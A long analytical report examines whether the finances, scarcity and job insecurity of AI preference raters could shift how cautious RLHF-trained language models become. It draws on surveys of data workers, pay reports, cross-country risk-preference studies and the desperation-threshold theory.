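# Do the economic circumstances of preference raters shift the risk attitudes that AI models learn?

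## How raters' judgments reach a model, and what "risk attitude" means

Companies train AI language models partly on the judgments of preference raters, who read two answers to the same question and record which is better. The companies then adjust the model to write more answers like the preferred ones. Some raters are low-paid contract workers, while others are well-paid professionals with no guarantee of another project. Economists have long studied whether people's finances change how they treat risk. If finances do have this effect, and it shows in the ratings, then raters' finances could partly determine how cautious or bold a model with millions of users is.

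Suppose a user with £20,000 in savings asks a chatbot whether to use it to open a bakery. One answer warns that new businesses often fail and suggests a weekend market stall first. The other explains how to find premises and encourages the user to go ahead. Neither answer is wrong, but a rater who reads both picks the one with the warning.

### From one choice to a trained model

The rater's choice is a preference label. The rating screen may also ask how strong the preference is. Raters for early versions of Anthropic's model Claude, for example, used an eight-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Developers usually reduce these ratings to a winner and a loser before training, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The winner may still be a poor answer, since the rater only has to prefer it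 to the other one.

A label also leaves out the reason for the choice. A rater weighs helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity together, as *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) points out, but the comparison records only one result. The bakery rater may have preferred the warning because it was better written, because it mentioned a market stall, or because the rater would never risk £20,000 on a bakery.

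The standard way to use such labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) outlines three stages. Developers first train the language model on example questions with good answers. They then train a reward model, a second model that takes a question and an answer and outputs one number. They fit it with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model, so that winning answers tend to get higher numbers than losing ones. In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from straying too far from where it started.

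One bakery label has almost no effect on this process. But if raters prefer warnings to encouragement in most of the pairs about money, the reward model will tend to score warnings higher, even on questions that no rater ever saw. The language model then trains on those scores, without the raters, and will learn to warn.

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the raters' labels. It raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model as the baseline. A bias in the labels can still reach the model.

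A model's caution also has sources other than its raters. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a long document of written principles. *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, rejects "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help and counts excessive caution as a risk just as real as harm. A company could therefore train a model to be bolder than its raters. It could also put the same message into the raters' instructions. Buyers of preference data agree detailed instructions with the firms that supply the raters, and outsiders seldom see them. If those instructions told raters to favour warnings whenever a user's savings are at stake, the bakery label would be weak evidence of the rater's own feelings.

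Developers also use AI models to produce labels, with one model comparing another's answers. Many teams new to the field use no new human data. Lambert reports that nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI labels behind the latest models, although professional workforces do produce data for the most popular ones. An AI labeller has no economic circumstances of its own, but it may have learned its standards from earlier human labels and could pass on those raters' leanings. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the same subject, Lambert lists as an open question whether raters follow their instructions or their own values, and describes the link from data to a model's behaviour as largely unaudited.

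### Risk attitude, patience and judgments of harm

Risk attitude is how much average payoff a person will give up to avoid uncertainty, or to take it on. Suppose a gamble has a 50% chance of paying £800 and a 50% chance of paying nothing, so it pays £400 on average. A person's certainty equivalent is the sure amount they value exactly as much as the gamble. Someone who would take a sure £320 over the gamble, but prefers the gamble to a sure £280, has a certainty equivalent of around £300. They would give up about £100 of average payoff to avoid the uncertainty, so they are risk-averse. A person with a certainty equivalent of exactly £400 is risk-neutral, and a person with a higher one is risk-seeking.

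In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2016) asked about 80,000 people in 76 countries to make choices of this kind. In the euro version, the draw paid €300 or nothing, and the first sure sum was €160. People who took the sure sum were next offered €80, while those who preferred the draw were offered €240. Five such questions narrow most people's certainty equivalents to a €10 range.

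A person's certainty equivalent depends on their circumstances as well as their tastes. A common textbook assumption is that satisfaction grows with the square root of a person's money, so each extra pound adds a little less than the one before. Someone with £100 who enters the £800 draw ends up with either £100 or £900. The square roots are 10 and 30, and their average is 20, the square root of £400. The certainty equivalent of the draw is therefore a gain of £300. If the same person started with £10,000, it would rise to about £396, and their choices would look bolder even though their tastes hadn't changed.

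On this assumption, people with less money act more cautiously, but pressing needs can change that. A tenant with £100 who must find £900 by Friday to avoid eviction gains little from a sure £300, and may well prefer the draw.

A rater's patience could matter too, because a new business costs money now and pays off later, if at all. Time discounting means valuing a payoff less because it comes later. Falk and colleagues measured it by offering €100 today against a larger sum in 12 months, and asked people to assume no inflation. A person who finds €125 next year as good as €100 today values next year's euro at 80 cents. More patient people also tended to be more willing to take risks, but the correlation within countries was only 0.21, so a finding about one trait is a poor guide to the other.

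Judgments of harm are different again, because the rater of the bakery answers has nothing at stake and has to guess how likely the user is to lose the money and how much the loss would hurt. Someone who has never had savings may see losing £20,000 as ruin, or as a problem that only comfortable people have. A rater with an ordinary attitude to their own gambles could have either reaction.

### Income, scarcity and precarity

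People use "struggling" to describe workers in several conditions that may have different effects. Income level is how much a person earns. Scarcity is having too little money for current needs, whether for a week or for years. Precarity is being unable to count on future work or pay, whatever one earns now. A rater on a modest but steady wage in a cheap town may have a low income without facing scarcity or precarity. A nurse with a permanent job whose car breaks down a week before payday faces scarcity but not precarity. A physicist who earns a high hourly rate checking model answers has enough money for now, but faces precarity because the project can close overnight.

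If low-paid raters favour warnings more than high-paid raters do, the cause could be their income, an unpaid bill or the fear of losing the contract. It could also be something merely correlated with pay, such as age, schooling or country.

A rater's judgments can reflect lasting influences, such as upbringing, beliefs or a settled dislike of debt, and temporary ones, such as worry in a week when the rent is due. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that research on raters has mostly dealt with lasting traits and has neglected the rater's state at the moment of judging, meaning mood, attention and self-control under the conditions of the work. They focus more on stress and distressing material than on money, and they offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but no results yet. The distinction also applies to money. Researchers can detect a trait by comparing different people, but to detect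 a state they need the same person's ratings at different times, for instance before and after payday.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also explain why using many raters may not solve the problem. If a thousand raters have bad weeks at different times, and those weeks push their judgments in different directions, the effects average out as labels accumulate. A persistent push in one direction does not average out, even if the raters never meet. It produces a mean shift, a change in the average probability that raters prefer one kind of answer. A pay cut that made most of a firm's raters warier for months could cause such a shift, and collecting more labels from them would measure it more precisely without reducing it.

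### Two kinds of caution in a model

People who call a language model "cautious" may mean either of two things. The first is that it picks the safer gamble. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) defines risk preference for models much as economists do for people, as the degree to which a chooser prefers a guaranteed outcome to a risky one with the same expected reward. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models a portfolio task and found all of them risk-averse, to differing degrees. They also found that fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) can give a model whatever risk attitude its owner wants, so it is at least possible for training data to change this kind of caution. But the models' preferences changed when the experimenters varied the prompts, so a single figure for a model's risk aversion may be unreliable.

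The second meaning is how readily a model hedges, adds warnings or refuses to help. The evidence suggests that training reduces this caution, at least for hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared preferred and rejected answers in existing preference data and found that human raters were biased against phrases that weaken a claim. A reward model showed the same bias. Newer reward models show it too. In tests for *One Bias After Another* (2026), every reward model scored confident wrong answers above hedged wrong answers, and the models' accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer expressed uncertainty.

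So models can be risk-averse in a portfolio task while the labels and reward models push them to sound sure. These results come from different models and tasks, and they do not prove that caution about risk and caution in wording are unrelated, but they do show why one should not be inferred from the other. In the bakery question, "Keep your savings where they are" is cautious advice with no hedging, while "It might work out, though it is hard to say" hedges heavily but does not advise against the venture. A risk-averse rater could prefer the first answer and teach the model both to advise against the venture and to do so without hedging.

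Researchers also need to measure refusal separately. *Preference learning in shades of gray* observes that some raters favour a strict refusal of a dangerous request, while others prefer an answer that steers the user somewhere safer. Both groups may dislike the danger equally and disagree only about how the model should respond. "Learned caution" covers all of these tendencies when they come from training, so researchers have to specify which one they measured.

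### The four steps

For raters' finances to shift a model's caution, four things have to be true.

1. Circumstances change attitudes. Household surveys can show whether poorer or less secure people choose differently, and experiments that change people's money, or their sense of it, can show whether the circumstances are the cause.
2. Attitudes change labels. Only studies that link ratings to facts about the raters bear directly on this. A person who avoids gambles at home may rate quite differently at work, on behalf of a stranger and with a page of instructions open.
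3. The change survives training. Mathematics can say when a mean shift among raters passes into a reward model, and training experiments with deliberately altered labels can check whether it does.
4. The change shows in the model's behaviour. Tests of released models can measure which gambles they pick and how often they warn or refuse, but a cautious result has many possible parents, among them written principles, AI labels and the text that the model first learned from.

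An effect can shrink or vanish at any of these four steps, and good evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. No known study has followed a single effect through all four, so the question is open.

The direction of any effect is also uncertain. The square-root example suggests that raters with little money would reward caution, but the example of the tenant facing eviction suggests that those in the worst trouble would reward risk. A rater with no savings may also think that a user with £20,000 to spare can afford to take a chance. An effect could even bypass the first step. A rater who fears losing the contract may pick whichever answer looks safest under the instructions, because a reviewer is less likely to object to it. Those labels would lean towards whatever the company asked for. If it asked for bold and direct help, labels from the most insecure raters might make a model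 less cautious than labels from other raters would.

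## Labour surveys: who rates AI answers and how they are paid

Public data do not show how many preference raters there are or what they earn. The nearest substitute is a survey of American data workers, who label, write, check and rate material for AI systems. The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA), ran it between April and July 2025 with TechEquity, which campaigns on working conditions in the tech industry. Their report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, combines the answers of 160 workers with 15 interviews. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced the results that September.

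### What American data workers earn

The median wage was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, which would come to $22,620 over a full year. One search rater in Missouri earned $14 an hour, 25 cents above the state minimum. More than half of the respondents had at least one other job. A quarter relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and 22% had been homeless at some point because they could not pay to move or find affordable housing. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, although their breakdown, 63% often and 26% sometimes, adds up to 89%.

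Hourly rates overstate what these workers earn for their time. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. Someone who is paid $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight unpaid earns $435 for 37 hours, or less than $12 an hour. Training was unpaid for 26% of respondents, and the tests that decide who may join a project were unpaid for 53%.

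The work could also stop without warning. Vendors, the firms that supply data workers to AI companies, often use automated systems that suspend people who miss a target. About 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension.

It is hard to judge how far these figures apply to other data workers. The organisers tested the questions on union members, then posted the survey on social media and circulated it through worker networks. The form, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, told respondents that the results would inform policy and help organisations build worker power. People with grievances had more reason to complete the ten-minute survey, so it probably overstates hardship among American data workers. Nobody can say by how much, because there is no full list of such workers to compare the sample with. The survey also excluded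 everyone outside the United States, including workers who earn far less, so it may make the world's raters look better off than they are.

### Preference rating and other data work

The form was open to anyone who had recently worked with data for AI systems, and it listed labelling, rating, reinforcement learning from human feedback and content moderation together. The pay figures therefore cover a mixed group of workers, and the share who were preference raters is unknown.

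These jobs differ in how much a worker's own attitude to risk can affect the result. A preference rater comparing two answers about opening a bakery can choose the more cautious one because they dislike risk. A worker outlining pedestrians in a photograph has almost no chance to express that dislike. Content moderators judge harm, but usually by a platform's rules, and their decisions may never be used to train a reward model. Google's search quality raters are closer to preference raters because they compare two sets of results side by side, but Google uses their choices to improve its search engine.

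Reports from Kenya also mix these jobs. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, describes a workforce that often earns just a few dollars a day. The article's main subject, Michael Geoffrey Asia, spent eight hours a day annotating pornography, then worked a second job as the hidden human behind AI sex chatbots. Another Kenyan labeller, Ephantus Kanyugi, told the news agency AFP about sorting and outlining wounds in crime-scene images (*Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work*, Dawn, 2025). Neither worker described comparing a chatbot's answers. Their accounts are good evidence that AI companies depend on some very poor workers, but they do not show how many preference labels come from such workers.

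Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who interviewed online data workers from 30 countries, told AFP that labellers are mostly between 18 and 30, live mainly in low-wage countries and earn little for their level of education. Comparing low-paid with high-paid raters would therefore often mean comparing younger people in one country with older people in another.

### From crowdworkers to professionals

Companies now recruit many raters from the professions. Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), based on interviews with more than 30 workers, describes this change. The data firms Scale AI and Surge AI hired thousands of people to write sample answers for ChatGPT and grade its responses. By about the start of 2025, people in the industry worried that this kind of grading produced chatbots that sounded smart but were too unreliable to be useful. AI companies then began paying professionals to set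 out exactly what good work looks like in their fields.

Mercor, whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, is one of the firms that supply these professionals. About 30,000 people work on its platform each week. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) lists bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors among the recruits of Mercor and its rivals. Many have lost work elsewhere. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that the recruits include laid-off corporate staff, underemployed writers, new graduates with advanced degrees, and people with full-time jobs who do this in their spare time.

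Some of them now write rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer must contain, and others grade answers against them, so much of their work is no longer choosing between two answers. One of Dzieza's interviewees, a former content marketer whom he calls Katya, wrote rubrics on her first project. On her second, she scored chatbot conversations for tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions, which this report counts as preference rating.

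Rubrics could change how a rater's caution affects a model. Suppose a banker writes the rubric for the bakery question and awards points for mentioning how often new businesses fail. Every grader who uses it will reward that warning, including graders who would have told the user to go ahead. This would shift influence from the graders' attitudes to risk to the banker's. Individual quirks are also less likely to cancel out among a small group of rubric writers.

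### From cents a task to $1,000 an hour

With this change, the range of pay has become very wide. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys in October 2026. The highest figure in recent coverage is $1,000 an hour, from the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Not all of the workers in the table below rate answers.

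| Date | Workers | Pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–July 2025 | US data workers | $15 an hour (median) | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| October 2025 | A Venezuelan labeller in Colombia | 5 to 25 cents a task | Dawn |
| October 2025 | Specialists at Outlier, a Scale AI subsidiary | $30 to $50 an hour (advertised) | Dawn |
| November 2025 | Video taggers at Mercor | $16 an hour, down from $21 | Dzieza |
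| February 2026 | The best-paid AI gig workers | $1,000 an hour | Advisor Perspectives |
| March 2026 | Kenyan data labellers | Often a few dollars a day | Koebler |
| October 2026 | Civil rights attorneys | $400 an hour (advertised) | PYMNTS |

Companies and workers disagree about how low the pay goes. AFP reported that Remotasks, another Scale AI subsidiary, pays around one cent for tasks that can take hours. Scale AI said its hourly rates at least match the minimum wage in each country where it operates.

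For the highest-paid work, an advertised hourly rate is a poor guide to earnings because it doesn't show how many hours of work there will be. Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day in total, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages a little over $130 a day each. A lawyer on $400 an hour would earn that much in 20 minutes, while a video tagger on $16 an hour would need more than eight hours.

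Advertised rates can also differ widely within a profession. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, compared advertisements for law, medicine and finance work open to US residents. On 4 December 2026 the median rate was $300 an hour at the best-paying platform and $24 at the lowest-paying. These too are advertised rates, and jobs in the same category may differ.

### Good pay without security

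The best-paid projects can end as abruptly as the worst-paid ones, which Dzieza attributes to how AI companies buy data. For example, a company finds that its model is weak at chemistry and asks a vendor for chemists. They work until there is enough data for a batch, then the project pauses while the company checks how the data affected the model. The company may then order more, ask for something different or switch vendors. Vendors keep more people on call than they need because independent contractors cost them nothing while idle. Mercor told Dzieza that its work is project-based and can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job.

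Katya's first project paused two days after she joined it and never resumed. She had been saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat. A linguist had steady work writing rubrics for a year, until the models improved so much that his questions no longer made them fail. He had then gone five months without any rubric work. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a television worker describes a project that was supposed to provide 20 hours a week for two months. It provided about 10 hours a week for two weeks and then closed one morning. At a constant hourly rate, that is about an eighth of the expected income.

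Dzieza also met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month but could not count on the next month's work, and so was insecure without being poor. A lawyer who earned the same from rating answers in the evenings, after a permanent day job, would be neither poor nor insecure. The survey shows a similar contrast among lower-paid workers. Independent contractors and full-time employees had almost the same median wage, at $20.50 and $21 an hour, but 56% of the contractors were not paid for training, compared with 10% of the full-time employees. American contractors also have no legal right to a minimum wage or overtime pay.

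"Low-income raters" is therefore too crude a category for this research. If insecurity makes raters warier but low income has no effect, a study comparing well-paid and badly paid raters could find no difference, because both groups contain many insecure people. Researchers might then wrongly conclude that money does not matter. To avoid this, they would have to ask about savings, other household income and how much each rater's hours vary from month to month, as well as the hourly rate.

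Insecurity can also affect thousands of people at once. In November 2025 Mercor ended a project on which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for Meta, although it had told them the work would last until the end of the year. It then invited them to do the same job for 24% less. The cut probably didn't affect any model's caution, because these workers were labelling videos. But if a vendor treated preference raters the same way, most of them would share the worry, and its effects on their ratings might not cancel out as they do when raters have bad weeks at different times.

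The terms of the work could change raters' labels without changing their attitudes to risk. Of the survey respondents, 69% had target times for their tasks, and more than half of those said the targets were often too short for accurate work. A rater for the vendor Telus said that raters who spent ten minutes on a five-minute task were paid for five. A former Outlier worker recalled having five minutes to read, grade and comment on a text as long as an essay. A rater in that position might skim both bakery answers and pick the one that looks more thorough. If economically insecure raters favoured warnings, researchers would have to rule out haste before attributing that preference to caution.

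The survey suggests that insecure raters may find it hard to play safe in the way the previous section considered, by choosing whatever the instructions seem to favour. Only 14% of respondents said their employer had made the standards for staying in the job completely clear. Some never learned why a reviewer had rejected their work.

### What laboratories disclose

AWU-CWA and TechEquity complain that tech companies reveal little about their data workers. They had to estimate how many the makers of the largest models rely on, and put the number at "likely tens of thousands" based on the size of contractors operating in the United States.

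The contracts also require secrecy. Dzieza found that projects have codenames and that managers call the buyer only "the client". Workers who discover whose model they are training are not allowed to tell anyone, including colleagues. Even with raters' bank statements, a researcher could not tell which model had learned from which rater. Academic datasets record some facts about their raters, but those raters are not the workforce behind a commercial model.

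OpenAI disclosed more about its raters in 2022, when it described an early model trained with RLHF in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. It had hired about 40 contractors, and 19 of them answered a voluntary survey. The published results cover gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not income or job security. OpenAI also selected the contractors partly for how closely their judgments matched those of its own researchers. Such screening could remove some of the differences that raters' circumstances would otherwise cause.

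### Labels from AI models and written principles

Raters' finances can affect a model only as far as human judgments still shape its training. Lambert notes that outsiders do not know what share of the labels used to train the latest models came from humans rather than AI. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes one way to divide the work. Human raters judged which answers were more helpful, while an AI model used written principles to judge which were less harmful. The raters' own views of harm would then have little direct effect on what the model refused, but their judgments could still affect the bakery advice, which most people would treat as a question of helpfulness.

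AI labels could dilute the effect of raters' money worries. Suppose these worries make human raters ten percentage points more likely to prefer warnings, and 80% of the labels come from AI models without that leaning. The shift across all the labels is then only two points. It would be larger if the AI labels had the same leaning. It would also be larger on questions about money or medicine if companies kept human raters for those subjects and used AI for the rest.

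Human raters also help build the AI systems that may replace them. One AI trainer told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about rating AI tasks "that were literally about rating AI tasks". A bias in the trainer's ratings could affect every label the resulting system produces, even after the trainer has left. Training a model on written principles relies even less on contract raters, although someone still has to decide whether an answer follows the principles.

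Spending on human work remains high. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. But sales figures are not enough to determine what proportion of labels come from humans, because vendors also sell rubrics, sample documents and voice recordings.

Some of the work that companies buy as human work is partly done by AI. Vendors forbid their workers to use chatbots, but a retail expert told Dzieza that she had started using three chatbots after her target time per task fell from eight hours to three and a half. A rater at GlobalLogic, which supplies workers to Google, said managers had told raters to ask Google's model, Gemini, when they did not know something, because independent research took too long. A rater who did that with the bakery question might pass on Gemini's view of the risk instead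 of their own.

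## Household surveys: how income goes with risk-taking and patience

No known dataset links preference raters' incomes to their attitudes to risk. The nearest evidence comes from surveys of the general public. In rich countries, most of these surveys find that people with less money choose a gamble over a sure sum slightly less often.

*Growth, Entrepreneurship, and Risk-Tolerance* (Bouchouicha and Vieider, 2019) measures how risk tolerance varies with income, using World Values Survey answers from about 107,000 people in 78 countries. Respondents said how much they resembled a person who values "adventure and taking risks", and placed their household on a ten-step income scale. The results are in standard deviations; someone one standard deviation above the average is ahead of about five people in six. Within countries, people with incomes one standard deviation higher scored only 0.07 standard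 deviations higher on risk tolerance, or 0.05 after allowing for age, sex, education and marital status. If the scores follow a bell curve, the richer of two people one standard deviation apart in income would be the more risk-tolerant about 52% of the time. The gap between men and women was several times larger, at 0.23 standard deviations.

The true link with income may be somewhat stronger than measured. People know only roughly where they stand in the national income distribution, and this error makes correlations with income look weaker. In a separate European survey, the income step on which people placed themselves had a typical correlation of 0.63 with their actual household income.

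Other data show the same pattern. Bouchouicha and Vieider list the Global Preference Survey, from which Falk and colleagues took the €300 draw described earlier, among the studies that found richer people more willing to take risks. A study of 17,000 Swedes, cited in Du Buisson de Courson's *The desperation threshold* (2026), found that people with less money were less likely to put their savings into risky assets such as shares, even after accounting for the total amount they invested.

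People with more money also tend to be more patient. In the Global Preference Survey, more patient people were more likely to save and had more education. A French and British study described below gave people a choice between €100 at once and a larger sum, from €110 to €170, in 90 days. People with the least money chose the €100 every time at more than twice the average rate.

### Poorer countries look bolder

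People in poorer countries tend to be more risk-tolerant than people in richer ones. The ten most risk-tolerant countries in the Global Preference Survey are all in the Middle East or Africa. In the World Values Survey, the correlation between a country's average risk tolerance and its GDP per head was −0.34. A country with a tenth of another's GDP per head scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on average. The pattern held when Bouchouicha and Vieider allowed for differences in age, education, geography and political institutions. They call it a "risk-income paradox" because, within a country, people with higher incomes tend to be more risk-tolerant.

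Patience, unlike risk-taking, rises with income on average both within countries and between them. The ten most patient countries in the Global Preference Survey are all in Western Europe or the English-speaking world. Sub-Saharan Africans tended to be both impatient and willing to take risks. Someone predicting raters' attitudes from national averages would therefore expect raters in poor countries to be impatient and willing to take risks, but someone predicting from income within a country would expect poor raters to be impatient and cautious.

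People have no money at stake when they answer a survey, but choices with real money show the same pattern. In *All over the map*, L'Haridon and Vieider (2019) ran paid gambles with 2,939 students in 30 countries, adjusting the sums for local prices. Students in Ethiopia, Nicaragua, Nigeria and Peru were among the most willing to gamble for gains, and those in Germany, Australia and the United States were among the least. There were exceptions, such as Indian students, who were nearly as cautious as those in rich countries. The estimates imply that a male American student would value a 50% chance of €20 at about €9.40, while a male student in a country with a tenth of American GDP per head would value it at about €10.10. The gamble pays €10 on average, so the first student is slightly risk-averse and the second is close to risk-neutral.

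University students in a poor country are more likely than their neighbours to come from comfortable families. Since richer people within a country tend to be bolder, this could exaggerate the gap between countries. It can't explain the whole pattern, because the World Values Survey used representative samples and found it too. Applying the result to a chatbot's advice also requires care, because students in poorer countries were more willing to gamble when they could only win, but gave losses more weight relative to gains. The user in the bakery example could lose £20,000, so a rater from a poor country who would gamble on a lottery with no possible loss might still be wary of the bakery.

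Economists have proposed long-term explanations for the differences in risk tolerance between countries. In one, risk-tolerant people had more children while economies were poor, and passed the trait on. In another, parents in dangerous or insecure places raise their children to cope with risk. Bouchouicha and Vieider found considerable support for the first in data on family size and little for the second. If either is right, much of the difference comes from upbringing or ancestry, and paying raters in a poor country more would not remove it.

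Results within poor countries are mixed. Studies in rural India and in Latin America found no link between income and risk tolerance. Among 340 rural adults in Madagascar, those who could not count on having enough food took more risks in paid gambles than those who could. A study of 206 Indian farmers found that the poorest and richest households took the most risks. Some behaviour in rich countries also contradicts the usual finding. American state lotteries pay back about 70 cents per dollar on average, yet Du Buisson de Courson reports that adults in the poorest 1% of postal areas spend about $600 a year on tickets, compared with $150 in the richest 1%.

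### The desperation threshold

One idea could explain both the caution and the gambling. Suppose two tenants each owe £500 in rent on Friday, and their landlord will evict anyone who pays less.

The first tenant has £450, and a friend offers either £30 for certain or a 50% chance of £60. Both offers are worth £30 on average. The sure £30 would bring the tenant to £480, which is still too little to keep the home. The gamble gives an even chance of reaching £510, so it is the better choice. It would still be better if the sure offer were £45, even though it pays £15 less on average.

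The second tenant has £520 and must either pay a £15 charge or take a 50% chance of losing £30. The average loss is £15 either way. Paying the charge leaves £505 and a secure home, while the gamble has a 50% chance of leaving £490 and no home. This tenant should pay the charge, and it would be worth paying up to £20 to avoid the gamble.

By the usual definitions, the first tenant looks risk-seeking and the second risk-averse. Yet they may have identical tastes, and only £70 separates them.

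The desperation threshold is the level of resources that just covers basic needs, which is £500 for these tenants. De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2026), in *Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on risk taking*, attribute its effect to needs that cannot be partly met. Someone with only nine-tenths of the rent, for example, can still lose their home. An extra pound is worth little to someone far below the threshold, a great deal to someone close to it, and little again to someone well above it. People just above the threshold should therefore be especially careful, and people below it should take gambles that could lift them back over it. People with plenty of money can take risks again, since a loss does not endanger their home or their next meal. A graph of risk-taking against resources is therefore V-shaped.

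The theory also predicts that risk-taking varies more among the poor than among the wealthy. A group of people near the threshold will include some just above it and some just below, while a group of wealthy people has no such divide. One person near the threshold may also cross it several times in a year.

In laboratory games with a threshold, such as a minimum score needed to win a prize, players switch between safe and risky options much as the theory predicts. These games show that people understand a threshold when an experimenter sets one, but not how many people face one in ordinary life. Du Buisson de Courson gathers studies from outside the laboratory that fit the theory, including those from Madagascar and India, but warns that the search was informal and probably favoured supportive results.

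### A year with 472 French and British adults

*Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* (de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle, 2025) is the most direct test among adults in rich countries. It used a panel of 232 French and 240 British adults invited to answer a survey every month from September 2022 to August 2023. Participants completed ten of the twelve surveys on average. The panel was not representative of either country. It had a larger share of people on low incomes than the general population, which is useful because the test needs participants who are in financial trouble.

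Each month, participants made seven hypothetical choices between a 50% chance of €800 and a sure sum, which rose in steps from €100 to €700. A risk-neutral person would take the gamble three or four times. Participants took it 2.3 times on average, so most people gave up some expected payoff for certainty.

De Courson and colleagues measured resources in two ways. The objective measure compared a household's monthly income with its rent or mortgage, water, energy and local taxes. The subjective measure was the sum of people's ratings of three personal risks: destitution, losing a suitable home and losing suitable work. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.27.

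The expected V appeared clearly only with the subjective measure, and only in one of two kinds of analysis. In an analysis that fitted two straight lines meeting at a turning point, risk-taking fell as subjective resources rose to that point, and then increased. The slope below the turning point was 19 times as steep as the slope above it, but only 3.9% of the answers were below it. A smooth curve did not fit the data significantly better than a single straight line. With the objective measure, a straight line fitted best, and people with more money took slightly more risks. The two-line analysis put 99% of the answers above the turning point, and the slope below it was indistinguishable from zero.

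The evidence that poorer people differ more from one another is firmer. Among people who found it "very difficult" to manage financially, the variance in risk-taking was 35% higher than among everyone else. For every dividing line between poorer and richer up to the midpoint of the panel, the variance was at least 17% higher on the poorer side. The theory also predicts that people with few resources will change their answers more from month to month. They did on the objective measure, but the result for the subjective measure was too weak to be reliable.

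The table shows how many people took the gamble in none of the seven choices and how many took it in at least five. Someone who took it five times preferred a 50% chance of €800 to a sure €500, although the gamble is worth only €400 on average. The first three rows come from the published paper and the others from an earlier draft, in which de Courson and colleagues also looked at hunger, food banks and financial strain.

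| Answers from | Never took the gamble | Took it five or more times | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.4% | 6.0% | 4,882 |
| The lowest 5% by objective resources | 34.7% | 8.4% | 242 |
| The lowest 5% by subjective resources | 23.7% | 12.0% | 243 |
| People finding it "very difficult" to manage | 41.4% | 6.4% | 254 |
| People in households that went hungry in the past week for lack of money | 33.7% | 14.0% | 330 |
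| People whose household used a food bank in the past month | 39.4% | 11.2% | 188 |

Extreme caution and extreme risk-taking were both more common in every deprived group, but extreme caution was always the more common of the two. Even in households that had gone hungry, people who refused every gamble outnumbered the boldest by more than two to one. Averages alone would have made most of these groups look cautious and hidden the minority who had become bolder. Whether averaged preference labels would hide such a split in the same way depends on the mathematics of reward models.

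These percentages are less certain than they look. They count monthly answers, and one person could give up to twelve, so the 243 answers in the third row may come from a few dozen people. The tests behind the comparisons appear to treat each answer as coming from a different person, which would overstate the evidence. The researchers also planned the tests for the V and for greater variance before they saw the data, but not this breakdown.

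They checked two other explanations, that poorer people misunderstood the questions and that they tended to give extreme answers of every kind. If poorer people had misunderstood, they should have contradicted themselves more, for example by refusing a good gamble after accepting a worse one. About 6.5% of all answers were inconsistent in this way, and people with fewer resources gave no more of them. On extreme answers, people with low subjective resources were more likely than average to take the immediate €100 every time, but less likely to wait every time. With the objective measure, the evidence was less clear, since the poorest group was also slightly more likely than average to wait every time.

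The subjective measure may have worked better because people know about savings, debts and coming expenses that one month's income does not reflect. But the answers could also be linked by mood, since someone panicking for an unrelated reason might report both a greater danger of destitution and a greater readiness to gamble.

Two of the subjective measure's three questions are about losing a home or a job, so it reflects insecurity more than low income. A well-paid specialist rater whose project might close tomorrow could score badly on it. The panel therefore gives some reason to suspect that insecurity affects risk-taking separately from pay, but its data on work are not detailed enough to separate the fear of losing a job from the fear of destitution.

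Interviews suggest that few people cross the threshold into desperation. Wolff, Carbuccia and colleagues, in *Living on the Edge*, surveyed 300 British adults and interviewed 14 people in France on very low incomes. Most of those who were barely meeting their basic needs put safety first. Cheating, stealing and other risky behaviour appeared only in rare cases of severe hardship with no outside help. Many people relied on relatives or public support, so they had more to draw on than their own income. A rater who earns very little but lives with employed parents may be further from the threshold than a better-paid rater who supports a family.

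### The same question at different incomes

A survey question has item bias if people with the same attitude answer it differently because they belong to different groups. Income could cause this in several ways.

The simplest explanation is that the same sum matters more to poorer people. Falk and colleagues scaled their sums to each country's median household income, so that the choices would be about equally important in Germany and in Ghana. But everyone within Germany faced the same €300 draw, which is 30% of a month's income for a household on €1,000 a month and 3% for one on €10,000. As in the earlier square-root example, people with identical tastes can value the same draw differently. A researcher who knew only their answers and incomes would conclude that poverty makes people dislike risk.

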